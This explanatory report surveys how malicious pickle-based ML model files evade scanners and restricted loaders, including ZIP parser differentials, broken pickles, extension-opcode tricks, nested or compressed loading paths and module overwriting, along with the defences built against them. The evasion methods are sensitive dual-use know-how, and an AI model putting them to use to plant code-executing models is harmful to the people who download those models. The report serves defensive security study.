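A nearly complete blocklist for one version of Python's standard library seems possible. The library is finite, its source code is public, and PickleCloak reduced it to 229 candidates, few enough for people to review. But in March 2026, after a year of frequent fixes, an advisory in GitLab's database still reported at least seven missing modules, which version 1.0.4 then added. Stricter tools have had the same problem. Fickling's developers extended their list of unsafe imports after a researcher bypassed it with two standard library modules,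 according to a notice on Vulners, a vulnerability database.

Other packages are a much larger problem. Every library on the victim's computer adds functions that a pickle can call, and each new release can add more. The scanner often runs on a different machine and cannot check which libraries the victim has. Its developers would need to look for dangerous functions in every package that an attacker might reasonably expect the victim to have, and repeat the search as the packages change. They also cannot block all of a large library such as NumPy, because many harmless models import functions from it.

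Scanner developers could also use automated search, by running a tool like PickleCloak before each release and adding what it finds to the blocklist. But the search depends on a list of risky functions that someone has to write first. That list can be incomplete too, since Liu and colleagues found 13 gadgets by extending theirs. They used a language model from December 2024, and newer models should be better at finding and testing exploits, for both attackers and defenders.

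Defenders have to find every gadget, because an attacker needs only one that works on the victim's machine. Picklescan and ModelScan are free to download, so an attacker can test a file privately and upload it only after it passes, as Ali and Case assume in their threat model.

As developers add functions with legitimate uses to the blocklist, the scanner will flag more harmless models, as it already does with `getattr`. Checkmarx favours allowlists, but concedes that a safe one would be hard to build and too rigid for many models. It advises avoiding pickle files from strangers.

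## When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

Even a complete blocklist would only help if the scanner examined the same pickle that the loader runs. A parser differential occurs when the two programs interpret the same bytes differently. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), picklescan has to interpret files exactly as PyTorch would, and any divergence is a potential vulnerability. This is hard because the two programs share little code. PyTorch uses its own ZIP reader and passes the pickle to Python's pickle machine, while picklescan uses Python's general-purpose ZIP library and pickle disassembler.

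Files that load normally but evade the scanner are dangerous. A file that the loader can't read is harmless, even if the scanner can read it. In most of the published cases, the scanner stopped with an error before reaching the payload, rather than mistaking it for something innocent. The attack then works only if the user or the hub lets the unscanned file through (failing open) instead of refusing it (failing closed).

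### File type

Up to version 0.0.30, picklescan chose a parser by checking the file's extension first. JFrog's *XRAY-720936* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-10155, explains that an extension associated with PyTorch, such as `.bin`, sent the file to picklescan's PyTorch parser. If the file was a plain pickle, that parser failed, and picklescan returned an error without trying its ordinary pickle parser. PyTorch's `torch.load` identifies the format from the file's contents, whatever the extension, so it still ran the pickle. JFrog reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed it on 2 September.

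GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) describes a later flaw in picklescan's magic-number check for older PyTorch files. Picklescan disassembled the pickle and looked for an opcode with the number written into it. PyTorch loads the pickle and checks the result, so it also accepts a number that the pickle computes while loading. Liu and colleagues had listed this flaw in 2025, months before picklescan 1.0.3 fixed it. A static scanner cannot copy PyTorch's check exactly without running the pickle. It can only make sure that a file that fails its own check still gets an ordinary scan.

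### ZIP archives

A ZIP archive records each file's name and some flags twice, once in the file's own header and again in a directory of all the files. It also stores a checksum for each file, a number calculated from the contents and used to detect damage. Python's `zipfile` library raises an error when these details don't match, but PyTorch's reader accepts some archives with mismatches.

Trevor Madge of Sonatype found two ways to exploit this difference against picklescan. In Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1944*, the name in a file's header did not match the name in the archive's directory. In Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945*, a header contained flags that `zipfile` did not accept. In both cases `zipfile` raised an error and picklescan examined nothing, while PyTorch ignored the discrepancy and loaded the model. Picklescan 0.0.23 fixed both flaws. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1945*, an entry in the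 security company's vulnerability database, the patch replaced the standard ZIP reader with a more tolerant one, `RelaxedZipFile`.

The maintainer had made picklescan's new reader tolerate the discrepancies Sonatype reported, but it still verified checksums, and this became CVE-2025-10156. JFrog's *XRAY-720938* (2025) reports that a single file with a wrong checksum stopped picklescan from going on to the other files in the archive. PyTorch does not notice the wrong checksum because its developers switch the check off by default when they build the software. OSV's *GHSA-mjqp-26hc-grxg* (2025) proposed switching it off in `RelaxedZipFile` too, and version 0.0.31 of picklescan fixed the flaw.

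JFrog demonstrated the problem with an existing public model, a text-embedding model from Jina AI whose archive happened to have a bad checksum. Hugging Face's own copy of picklescan also ended in an error on that model. Since ordinary public models can have this fault, a damaged archive is poor evidence of an attack.

The severity ratings for these flaws are hard to compare. Sonatype rated each of its two flaws 5.3 out of 10, and JFrog rated the checksum flaw 9.3, although all three have much the same effect.

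Sonatype also found a flaw in how picklescan read PyTorch archives. According to Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan*, the scanner used file extensions to find pickles inside an archive, so it skipped a second pickle with an unusual extension, even though `torch.load` could still load it. Picklescan version 0.0.23 also fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-1889. Users were less likely to notice it than the others because picklescan completed the scan without reporting an error.

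### Broken pickles and the nullifAI models

The pickle machine executes each opcode as it reaches it, without first checking that the rest of the stream is valid. ReversingLabs, a software security company, found that in early 2025 picklescan validated the whole pickle first and looked for dangerous functions only if the pickle passed.

The company's researchers tested this with a pickle whose payload wrote a small text file, and a copy with one stray opcode near the end. Picklescan flagged the valid pickle, but for the broken copy it printed an error and no warning about the dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when loading the broken copy, but only after the payload had written the text file.

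The test followed from two malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face and disclosed in February 2025, naming the technique nullifAI. Each model's pickle stream began with a reverse shell, a payload that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The stream was broken shortly after the payload. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs reporting them on 20 January, and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

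According to ReversingLabs, these models probably evaded picklescan because their makers had packed them in the 7z format instead of ZIP, so the scanner probably never reached the pickle. The usual account, given for example in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, is that the broken pickles got the models past the scanner.

But `torch.load` can't open 7z archives either, so the scanner and the loader handled the packing the same way. A victim who loaded one of these models normally would have seen an error. The payload would have run only if someone had unpacked the archive first and loaded what was inside. Picklescan did have a flaw, but the evidence for it comes from ReversingLabs' own test files.

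Nobody has established who made the two models. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method. Help Net Security notes signs that researchers made them, but also cites JFrog's view that researchers' uploads usually avoid doing harm, whereas these opened a working reverse shell. Judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months.

Scanners have also stopped reading too early. Pradhan and colleagues describe "stacked" pickles, in which one file contains several pickles that the loader reads in turn. Scanners examined only the first pickle, so they missed payloads in later ones until developers patched the tools.

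The mistake in how picklescan and ModelScan searched for STACK_GLOBAL's arguments made them quit with an error on files that the pickle machine could load. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* reports that such files also got past Hugging Face's online scanners.

### Imports that leave no name in the file

The extension opcodes EXT1, EXT2 and EXT4 import an object by its number in Python's extension registry. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can change this registry while it loads, so that a number later in the file refers to a dangerous function. A scanner that lists opcodes finds the number but can't determine which function Python will import.

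Qin and colleagues wrote two test files that did this. ModelScan read both to the end and reported nothing. Picklescan flagged the import of the registry's management module, which it did not recognize, but did not identify the function that would eventually run. If picklescan labelled this import only as suspicious, its exit code would still have indicated a clean file. Fickling could not parse either file because of a bug.

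ModelScan parsed the files without trouble, so a more tolerant parser would not have helped. The meaning of an extension opcode's number depends on the state of the registry when Python reaches the opcode. The scanner therefore has to track the changes the file makes to the registry, as Qin and colleagues' own scanner does. A cruder precaution would be to flag every file that uses an extension opcode, including any harmless ones.

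### Disagreements inside Python

A scanner that uses Python's own disassembler, pickletools, may still read opcodes differently from Python's loader. Python has three separate pickle parsers: the fast C loader it normally uses, an older loader written in Python, and pickletools. Pickle has no official specification that defines which parser is correct, so Applegate and Kellas compared the three with one another.

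Their tool, PickleFuzzer, generates random but well-formed pickles, by default with up to 20 opcodes before STOP. It passes each one to all three programs and compares the errors they raise and what they have stored by the end. It found 14 discrepancies, four of which could get a malicious file past a scanner. By May 2026 Python's developers had released six fixes.

Scanner developers do not control these differentials, because pickletools comes with Python. Installing a new version of picklescan does not repair pickletools, so the operator has to update Python as well. PickleFuzzer is designed to exclude malformed pickles and would not have found the weakness that ReversingLabs demonstrated, so 14 is a minimum count of the differentials.

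### A survey of loading paths

Liu and colleagues tried to find every path through which the main frameworks load a pickle. Using CodeQL, a source code analysis tool, they traced calls from each framework's public loading functions to Python's pickle loader. They then read the code along each path and confirmed with a test file that a payload would run. They found 22 paths in five frameworks: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo.

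To see which paths the scanners could follow, they used the most obvious payload, a call to `os.system`, which any scanner that reached the pickle should have recognised. The same four scanners they had tested on the gadgets all missed 19 of the 22 paths.

| How the file holds the pickle | Loading paths | Handled by at least one scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 1 | 1 |
| In an archive (ZIP or TAR) | 2 | 1 |
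| Compressed | 6 | 0 |
| In an archive that is then compressed | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed, then put in an archive | 6 | 0 |
| In an archive inside another archive | 4 | 1 |
| In an archive inside another archive, then compressed | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 3 |

Coverage was incomplete even on the three paths in the last column. ModelScan could read PyTorch's ZIP files but missed a pickle in a Keras ZIP file, and Hugging Face's scanner missed pickles in both Keras and NumPy archives. Only Protect AI's service could scan a ZIP archive inside another, and it failed when the outer archive was a Keras file.

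The 22 paths are somewhat less varied than they seem, because the count includes each compression method separately and then again for NeMo, which can load Joblib files from inside its own archives. A scanner that unpacked Joblib's six compression methods and looked inside TAR archives would cover most of the list. But many of the paths are ordinary features that no framework developer would think of as a security problem. Joblib offers compression to make files smaller, and PyTorch can still load old models in the TAR-based format it gave up in version 1.6.

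Liu and colleagues also searched the code of picklescan, ModelScan and the libraries these use for errors that a file could trigger while still loading in a framework. They found nine, and files that triggered seven of them got past all four scanners. Two of the nine occurred in both picklescan and ModelScan and involved the STACK_GLOBAL search and the magic number. One occurred only in ModelScan, and six came from Python's `zipfile` library. Picklescan 0.0.26, the version they tested, already had the relaxed ZIP reader but handled none of those six.

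### How the maintainers replied

When Liu and colleagues reported the loading paths, the frameworks' maintainers disagreed about whether there was anything to fix.

The Keras team accepted the report and, in version 3.9.0, closed the path through a NumPy archive inside a Keras file. The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that loading PyTorch files from inside its archives was intentional. NVIDIA restricted what NeMo could load through Joblib but left the path through PyTorch open. It agreed that the problem was valid but said it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable", and recorded it in a risk register for review after a year.

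TorchServe's answer is defensible, because the tool is meant to load PyTorch models and the danger comes from the pickle inside, however many layers surround it. But if framework developers keep these loading paths for good reasons, scanner developers have to handle all of them, including any that a later release adds. Reports on nested ZIP archives and compressed Joblib files were among those that led Protect AI to upgrade its online scanner. More than 40 of the researchers' other reports to its bug bounty programme were still awaiting review when they wrote the paper.

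### Newer scanners and a live attack

Ali and Case retested ten loading cases from this work using the scanner versions from their gadget test. ModelScan caught two, picklescan and Fickling each caught three, and ModelAudit caught five.

Five of the ten cases were Joblib files with different kinds of compression, and no static scanner caught any of them because none supported compressed Joblib files. ModelAudit caught all of the other five. Oddly, ModelScan missed a payload in an ordinary PyTorch ZIP file, a format that an older version could read in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different payloads, so the miss may have had more to do with the function the payload called than with the archive format.

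Qin and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a separate test later in 2026, when picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling each failed to scan any of seven loading-path examples. Developers had corrected individual errors, such as the one in picklescan's STACK_GLOBAL search, but had added little support for unfamiliar packaging.

The retest included PyTorch's old TAR format, and only ModelAudit caught it. By then someone had used the format in a live attack. On 27 March 2026 a repository labelled as a version of Qwen2, a language model, appeared on Hugging Face. The weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was 10.2 kB and held little more than a command to open a reverse shell. None of the hub's scanners flagged it. After three days online and 108 downloads, it was detected by ModelShield, Ali and Case's dynamic scanner.

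Ali and Case know of no earlier use of this loading path outside research, though Liu and colleagues had described it publicly in 2025. Hugging Face removed the model within two days, and Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's server, also took action. The 108 downloads do not measure the number of victims, because some may have come from automated tools, and PyTorch's restricted mode, now the default, should refuse to import the function that ran the command. Comparing the file's size with that of the model it supposedly contained would have exposed this attack without any parsing.

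### Failing open and failing closed

Many of these differentials would have been harmless if the people running the scanner had rejected any file that caused a scan error. Picklescan reports a failed scan through its exit code, but a script that checks only for the "malware found" code will still let the file through. Similarly, a hub that warns users only when a scanner finds something will show no warning for a file whose scan failed.

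A scanner's label can also hide its failure to scan a file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that when a file on Hugging Face was in an unsupported format, JFrog's scanner returned "not a model" and Protect AI's returned "No issue". A user would reasonably take "No issue" to mean that the scanner had examined the file. None of the hub's scanners supported Skops, a format that Hugging Face promotes as secure.

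JFrog recommends that organisations fail closed, removing a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason. This rule would have stopped the plain pickle with a PyTorch extension, the inconsistent ZIP archives and the broken pickles before anyone had written a patch, but it would also have removed Jina AI's harmless model.

The number of harmless files rejected by failing closed depends heavily on the scanner. Qin and colleagues ran the tools on 685 pickle models for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and found no malicious behaviour in any of them when they checked by hand. Picklescan managed to scan 98.4% of these files and ModelScan 69.5%, so failing closed would have rejected about 11 files with Picklescan and about 209 with ModelScan. A company could review 11 rejected files by hand, but rejecting 209 would push people to switch the rule off.

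Failing closed doesn't help when the scanner finishes normally but misses something. The second pickle with the unusual extension caused no error, and neither did the extension opcodes in ModelScan. A hub could reduce these silent misses by accepting a pickle-based file only when the scanner confirms that it identified the format and read every part that the framework would load. Scanner developers could also stop imitating the frameworks' unpacking code and use the real loader to find the pickle, intercepting it before anything runs, as Qin and colleagues do. Their scanner then depends on knowing which loader the user will choose, because another framework can process the same file differently.

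## Allowlists and restricted loaders

A restricted loader checks a model file as it loads it, without a separate scanner. It compares every import with an allowlist and stops with an error if the name is missing. This blocks dangerous functions that nobody has reported, but it also rejects harmless models that need a function the list's maintainers overlooked.

A scanner can use an allowlist too, as Fickling does, but a parser differential can still defeat it. A restricted loader avoids most of that problem because the same program checks the opcodes and executes them. However, a false alarm does more harm in a loader, because the user of a scanner can overrule it, whereas a loader that refuses a harmless file leaves the user without a model. Qin and colleagues chose to build a scanner partly because scanners don't interfere with normal loading. A model hub has to rely on a scanner because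 it can't control how people load the files they download.

### PyTorch's weights_only mode

Kellas and colleagues describe PyTorch's `weights_only` mode as the only restricted loader for pickle models before their own. PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13, in November 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6. The mode replaces Python's pickle machine with a smaller one that implements only the opcodes PyTorch needs to load ordinary weights. The table is based on an early version of the mode's source code.

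| Opcode | Python's pickle machine | `weights_only` |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports any module and fetches any object from it | Looks up the name in a fixed dictionary, then in the user's own additions, and otherwise stops |
| REDUCE | Calls any callable | Calls only callables from those two lists |
| NEWOBJ | Creates an instance of any class | Accepts only PyTorch's Parameter class and classes the user has added |
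| BUILD | Restores the state of any object | Accepts only tensors, parameters, OrderedDicts and classes the user has added |
| APPEND, APPENDS | Add entries to any object that supports it | Add entries only to lists |
| STACK_GLOBAL, INST, OBJ, EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Import or call objects | Stop with an error |

The fixed dictionary contains PyTorch's tensor and number types, the functions that reassemble tensors, and two classes from Python's `collections` module, OrderedDict and Counter. It maps names to the objects themselves, so the loader never imports a module because a pickle names it. A file therefore can't run a module's top-level code just by naming the module.

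The dictionary with `layers` = 2 and `width` = 64 loads normally in this mode. At GLOBAL, the loader finds `collections.OrderedDict` in its list and puts the class on the stack. At REDUCE, it confirms that the class may be called, and the remaining opcodes fill in the entries. If the file had named a function that runs shell commands, loading would have stopped at GLOBAL, before any call.

### Extending the list or switching it off

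Many models need functions outside PyTorch's list. When the loader meets one, it shows an error message with two options. The user can load the file again with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code, or add the missing function to the list, either for the rest of the program's run with `add_safe_globals` or for a single block of code with `safe_globals`. Both options come with a warning to use them only for files from a trusted source. In the early source code, the loader also blocks everything from four system modules, including `os` and `sys`, even if the user has added it to the list.

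PyTorch provides a function that lists the names in a pickle that are not on the allowlist before the file is loaded. It reads the pickle statically, so it omits types that the pickle constructs while loading, such as NumPy's number types. A user can therefore approve every name it lists and still get an error.

Approving a name requires some expertise, because the user has to judge what the function could do with any arguments an attacker chooses. Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, also relies on users' judgment. Its loader lists the untrusted types in a file and won't load the file until the user approves them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* concludes that the security of Skops depends partly on how well users can review those types.

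Often a library decides for the user whether to load a model in restricted mode. Flair, a text-processing library, needs functions outside PyTorch's list, and Kellas and colleagues found that its loading function switches restricted mode off. PyTorch's documentation recommends switching it off for old checkpoints that contain a whole network object instead of a state dict. An administrator can override these choices with an environment variable that forces every call to `torch.load` into restricted mode, but models that need functions outside the list will then fail to load.

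To measure how many models this affects, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models and compared their imports with PyTorch's default list. In 219 of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the list omits. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the missing functions came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. Pradhan and colleagues found a much lower rate among popular text-generation models, where the mode rejected 54 of 3,000 (1.8%). The difference probably reflects the kinds of model in each sample, since a file that holds only a state dict rarely needs unusual functions.

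A state dict also leaves out the code that defines the network, so the user has to import, download or copy that code separately. If it comes from the same untrusted source as the weights, `weights_only` gives no protection against it.

### Flaws in the restricted mode

The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found two serious flaws in `weights_only`. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) reports the first, CVE-2025-32434, which let a model file run code on the victim's machine even with the mode on. The advisory rates the flaw critical but does not explain its cause. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which affected versions up to 2.5.1 (CVE Program, 2025). People who got the mode by default therefore already had the fix. Those at risk had turned the mode on themselves in an older version, and Zhou noted that PyTorch's documentation had described doing so as safe.

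The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, involved opcodes that the mode permits. In the early source code, APPEND checks that it is adding to a list, but SETITEM and SETITEMS don't check that they are modifying a dictionary. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that a file could apply these opcodes to other types of object and corrupt the program's memory. A file could also declare a different number of tensor elements than it contained. Either error could let an attacker run code. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 2.10.0 as the fix.

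A stricter list of names alone would not have prevented the second flaw, because the loader did not check what permitted operations did to memory. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had found no exploitation by 30 January 2026 (CVE Program, 2026), but this is weak evidence because the advisory had appeared only three days earlier.

PyTorch's developers had warned of this kind of problem shortly before, in October 2025, when they added the mode's limits to the documentation. According to the current text, the mode doesn't prevent denial-of-service attacks, in which a file makes the program crash or hang, and memory corruption "might still be possible". Even a file that loads cleanly can produce an unexpected object that causes memory corruption later, when the user's code works with it.

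An attacker might also be able to chain several permitted functions to do something harmful. Researchers have built such chains against allowlists in other software, but Qin and colleagues know of none that works against PyTorch's.

### Fickling's allowlist

Fickling's scanner uses an allowlist. Among the files it could scan in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, it missed one of the malicious files (1.2%) and flagged 99.5% of the harmless ones, so its warnings give users almost no information.

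Qin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Fickling's default list, which permits only a few built-in Python types such as `set` and `bool` and nothing from machine learning libraries. The result is therefore little evidence about Trail of Bits' longer list, which ought to raise fewer false alarms.

Expanding the default list may not be enough, however. Pradhan and colleagues tested an earlier version of Fickling, which flagged 2,834 of 3,000 popular harmless models. The 15 libraries that caused the most alarms were all on PyTorch's allowlist, so the researchers added that list to Fickling's. Fickling still flagged 2,374 models. Nearly all of these still failed its separate analysis of how a file uses its data, though it now gave them a less severe rating.

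### PickleBall: a separate list for each type of model

PyTorch's allowlist has to serve every model, so it can't include all the functions that individual libraries need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a separate allowlist for each type of model. They reasoned that a harmless pickle only needs to rebuild an object of a known class, and that the library's source code shows most of what this requires. PickleBall therefore generates the allowlist by analysing the library's code, without relying on the model file.

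The tool produces two lists, one of callables that a pickle may import and a shorter one of callables that it may also call with REDUCE. It builds them as follows:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class defines `__reduce__`, the method that tells pickle which function will rebuild the object.
3. If so, it adds that function to both lists and puts the types of the function's arguments, and of any saved state, in the queue.
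4. If not, it adds the class to the import list and puts its subclasses and the types of its attributes in the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

In an example from the paper, the class `Model` has one attribute, a `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds it to the import list and puts `Tensor` in the queue. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for reading weights from a file on disk, so PickleBall adds that function to both lists. A pickle of this model may import `Model` and the reading function, but it may call only the reading function through REDUCE.

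When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the two lists. It also prevents the pickle from renaming a callable to match one it is allowed to call. If the pickle imports something outside the list, PickleBall substitutes a stub, an empty object that raises a security error if anything later uses it. This allows a model to load when the missing item is unneeded, such as a leftover record of the training settings.

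PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library on a laptop, and enforcing the lists added a median of 1.75% to loading time. The researchers had to manually edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries because the analysis software could not read some newer Python features. For much of PyTorch, which is partly written in C, they used the `weights_only` list instead.

The resulting lists were also wider than necessary. They permitted 767 to 1,816 imports per library, although models from a single library used at most 63. The lists of permitted calls, which matter more for security, were much shorter, with 61 to 64 entries.

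### What PickleBall blocked and rejected

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files in the test under every library's lists. The test was fairly easy, because 82 of the files came from Hugging Face and used functions such as `eval` that no reasonable allowlist would include. The researchers made the other two to evade scanners. `weights_only` also blocked all 84. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 and judged it harmless.

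The 252 harmless models were a harder test. PickleBall loaded 201 of them, and these gave the same outputs as when loaded normally. `weights_only` loaded 157 and rejected all 95 models from four libraries. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but rejected two models that `weights_only` accepted.

| Library | Harmless models | Rejected by `weights_only` | Rejected by PickleBall | Cause of PickleBall's rejections |
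|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 51 | 36 | Inconsistent names |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 12 | 8 | Inconsistent names |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 14 | 4 | Attributes added after the object was created (3), old library version (1) |
| flair | 18 | 18 | 1 | Attribute added after the object was created |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 0 | 2 | A second pickle loaded during use |
| 11 others | 149 | 0 | 0 | |
| Total | 252 | 95 | 51 | |

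YOLO models account for 44 of the 51 rejections. Kellas and colleagues found that these files sometimes leave out part of a module's name. For example, PickleBall's list might contain `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the file refers to `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead attribute the YOLOv11 rejections to customised or potentially dangerous functions such as `getattr`. Developers could probably correct inconsistent names with a translation table, but they could not safely permit `getattr`.

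The remaining rejections come from the limits of reading source code. A program can add attributes to an object after creating it, and these don't appear in the class definition. One PyAnnote model needed a class that the library keeps only as an unused placeholder for old files, so PickleBall left it off the allowlist. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly, but when the researchers used them, they opened another pickle that called something outside the allowlist.

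PickleBall can't prevent an attacker from using permitted functions in a harmful order or with harmful arguments. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that does this. Their threat model excludes tampering with the library code on the user's machine.

### ShadowPickle and the trusted environment

Pradhan and colleagues' ShadowPickle attacks depend on the Python installation around the model as well as on the model file. Each attack requires the victim to do something in addition to loading the file:

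- In the PyPI attack, the pickle calls an existing public package that can run code. The victim must install the package and switch off `weights_only`.
- The external-module attack uses a Python file that accompanies the model. The victim must download this file too and switch off `weights_only`.
- For the overwritten-module attack, the victim must install a package from the attacker that replaces an allowlisted part of Python with an altered version. `weights_only` can stay on.

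The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 popular text-generation models, which gave them 3,000 malicious files, and also tested 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | PyPI attack: caught (of 1,000) | External module: caught (of 1,000) | Overwritten module: caught (of 1,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
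| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |

The first two attacks evade the blocklist scanners but fail against PyTorch's default settings. The third alters OrderedDict, which nearly every PyTorch model uses. The `weights_only` mode caught 39 of these files, but only because they happened to apply BUILD to an ordinary dictionary, which the mode forbids. After the researchers adjusted the attack, it caught none.

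Fickling's score is perfect largely because it flags nearly everything. When Pradhan and colleagues added PyTorch's allowlist to it, Fickling began accepting OrderedDict, and its detections of the third attack fell from 1,000 to zero.

The paper calls the overwritten-module attack the first to bypass `weights_only`, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because the victim must first install the attacker's package. Installing a Python package can itself run the attacker's code, as in the earlier case of model files that called `pip`. Even if the installation ran no code, the altered `OrderedDict` would be available to other Python programs on the machine, many of which use that class. The attacker could put the payload in that class and would not need the model file.

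The attack could still have some practical value. The package only needs a general ability to run code, and the model file can supply the payload later, so someone who inspects only one of them may miss the danger. Victims might also install the package without much thought, since some model repositories include a `requirements.txt` file that lists packages to install. The researchers found 31 such files among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, about 1%.

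The result shows that every allowlist of names assumes the code under an approved name on the user's machine is the code the list was meant to approve. `weights_only` takes OrderedDict from the local Python installation and has no independent copy to compare it with. Qin and colleagues state the same assumption explicitly in their threat model.

Pradhan and colleagues propose checking where Python loaded each allowlisted module from. A standard library module should not come from the folder that holds installed packages. With this check, `weights_only` caught all 1,000 files and rejected no additional harmless models. But an attacker who can already run code on the machine could edit the original module in place or remove the check from PyTorch.

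## Scanners that analyse how a function is used

Blocklists and allowlists identify a function only by its name, so they cannot distinguish malicious from harmless uses of functions like `getattr`, which ordinary models and attackers both use. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched about 706,000 Hugging Face model repositories for functions that scanners treat as dangerous. In pickle files, they reported 3,775 uses of `getattr` and only 78 of all the other functions combined, including `eval` and `os.system`. They examined the arguments of the `getattr` calls and found no attack.

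A pickle contains the arguments passed to a function, and its later opcodes show what happens to the function's result. A static scanner can analyse both if it tracks the stack instead of only listing imports.

### Fickling's decompiler

Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, turns a pickle into readable Python. It has its own version of the pickle virtual machine, which works through the opcodes without importing or calling anything. Where Python would call a function, Fickling writes the call as a line of code and assigns the result to a variable such as `_var0`.

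To demonstrate this, the company added a harmless call to a pickle that held a short list. Fickling decompiled the file to two lines:

```
_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')
result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]
```

The first line shows the added call and its argument, which picklescan would leave out of its report. The second line is the original list.

Some of Fickling's checks search this reconstructed program for unsafe imports and calls to functions such as `eval`. Another searches for unused variables and would report `_var0` here, because the program never uses its value after the call. In an ordinary model file, a function call builds part of the model, so its result normally ends up in the finished object. An attacker usually wants only the call's side effect, such as running a command, and doesn't need the value it returns.

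An unused variable is fairly weak evidence, and Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) gives an unsafe import much more weight. The check is also easy to pass. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67748* (2025) describes files that passed as safe because they performed a trivial operation on the otherwise unused value, a flaw that Fickling 0.1.6 fixed. GitLab's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026) reports that one extra opcode after a call could remove every warning, even when the call opened a network connection or created a file. Version 0.1.8 fixed this flaw.

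Fickling's developers do not count bypasses of the unused-variable check as security flaws, according to OSV's *GHSA-r48f-3986-4f9c* (2026). They responded to that report by adding modules to their list of unsafe imports, so Fickling's verdict still depends mainly on the names of imports. The check also flags harmless models, and in the ShadowPickle tests it did so even after the researchers added PyTorch's allowlist to Fickling.

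The translation into Python can also lose information. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22612* (2026) describes imports that were present in the opcodes but missing from the reconstructed program. GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026) describes a type of call that disappeared if the pickle discarded its result, and none of Fickling's nine checks could then detect it. In the comparison of three scanners in *Beyond F1* (2026), every family of malicious files that Fickling caught was also caught by ModelScan, ModelAudit or both.

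### MalHug and taint analysis

A payload can be an entire Python script, stored as text and passed to a function that runs it. Fickling shows such a script as one long string. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, which also analysed the code inside the string. It processed a PyTorch file as follows:

1. It extracted the pickle from the archive and disassembled it with pickletools.
2. If it found suspicious opcodes, it used Fickling to decompile the pickle.
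3. It took any Python code out of the arguments of the function calls.
4. It ran a taint analysis on this code, which traces data from a "source" to a "sink".
5. It searched for known patterns, such as malicious shell commands and disguised code, that a taint analysis would not recognise.

A source might be the computer's environment variables, which can contain passwords, and a sink might be a function that sends data over the network. Harmless programs often use one or the other. MalHug looked for code that passed data from a source to a sink, which suggests theft.

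Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran MalHug for more than three months on its own copy of Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues report that MalHug identified 91 malicious models, 76 of them in pickle or related formats. Some were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm.

The deployment showed that this kind of analysis could run on a whole hub, but it did not measure how many malicious files the analysis missed. Zhao and colleagues had no good collection of known malicious models to test against, and they compared MalHug with other scanners by features rather than detection rates. MalHug also used Fickling and ModelScan to select suspicious files, so any malicious file they missed never reached the taint analysis.

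### How DITTO follows a pickle

DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the pickle's own operations. It first calls the framework's own loader, such as `torch.load`. The loader unpacks the file as usual, but DITTO intercepts the pickle before Python can execute it. DITTO supports six loading functions and chooses one by the file's extension unless the user specifies another.

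An emulator then works through the opcodes. It carries out routine ones, such as those that push a string or fill a new dictionary. When an opcode would import an object outside PyTorch's `weights_only` allowlist, or call or alter such an object, the emulator creates a symbol instead. Each symbol has a number and records the operation and its inputs. If a later opcode uses the symbol, the emulator creates another one that refers back to it. This also lets DITTO follow changes to Python's extension registry, which the other scanners could not.

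DITTO uses the allowlist only to decide which operations need analysis. A name outside the list is not a finding in itself.

Each recorded operation is called a state, and a model produces 2,995 of them on average, mostly routine. DITTO shortens the record by working backwards from the risky operations:

1. It puts every risky call, risky alteration and unresolved import in a queue.
2. It takes a state from the queue and, if it has not already kept that state, keeps it.
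3. It looks up the inputs of the newly kept state and adds the states that produced them to the queue.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.
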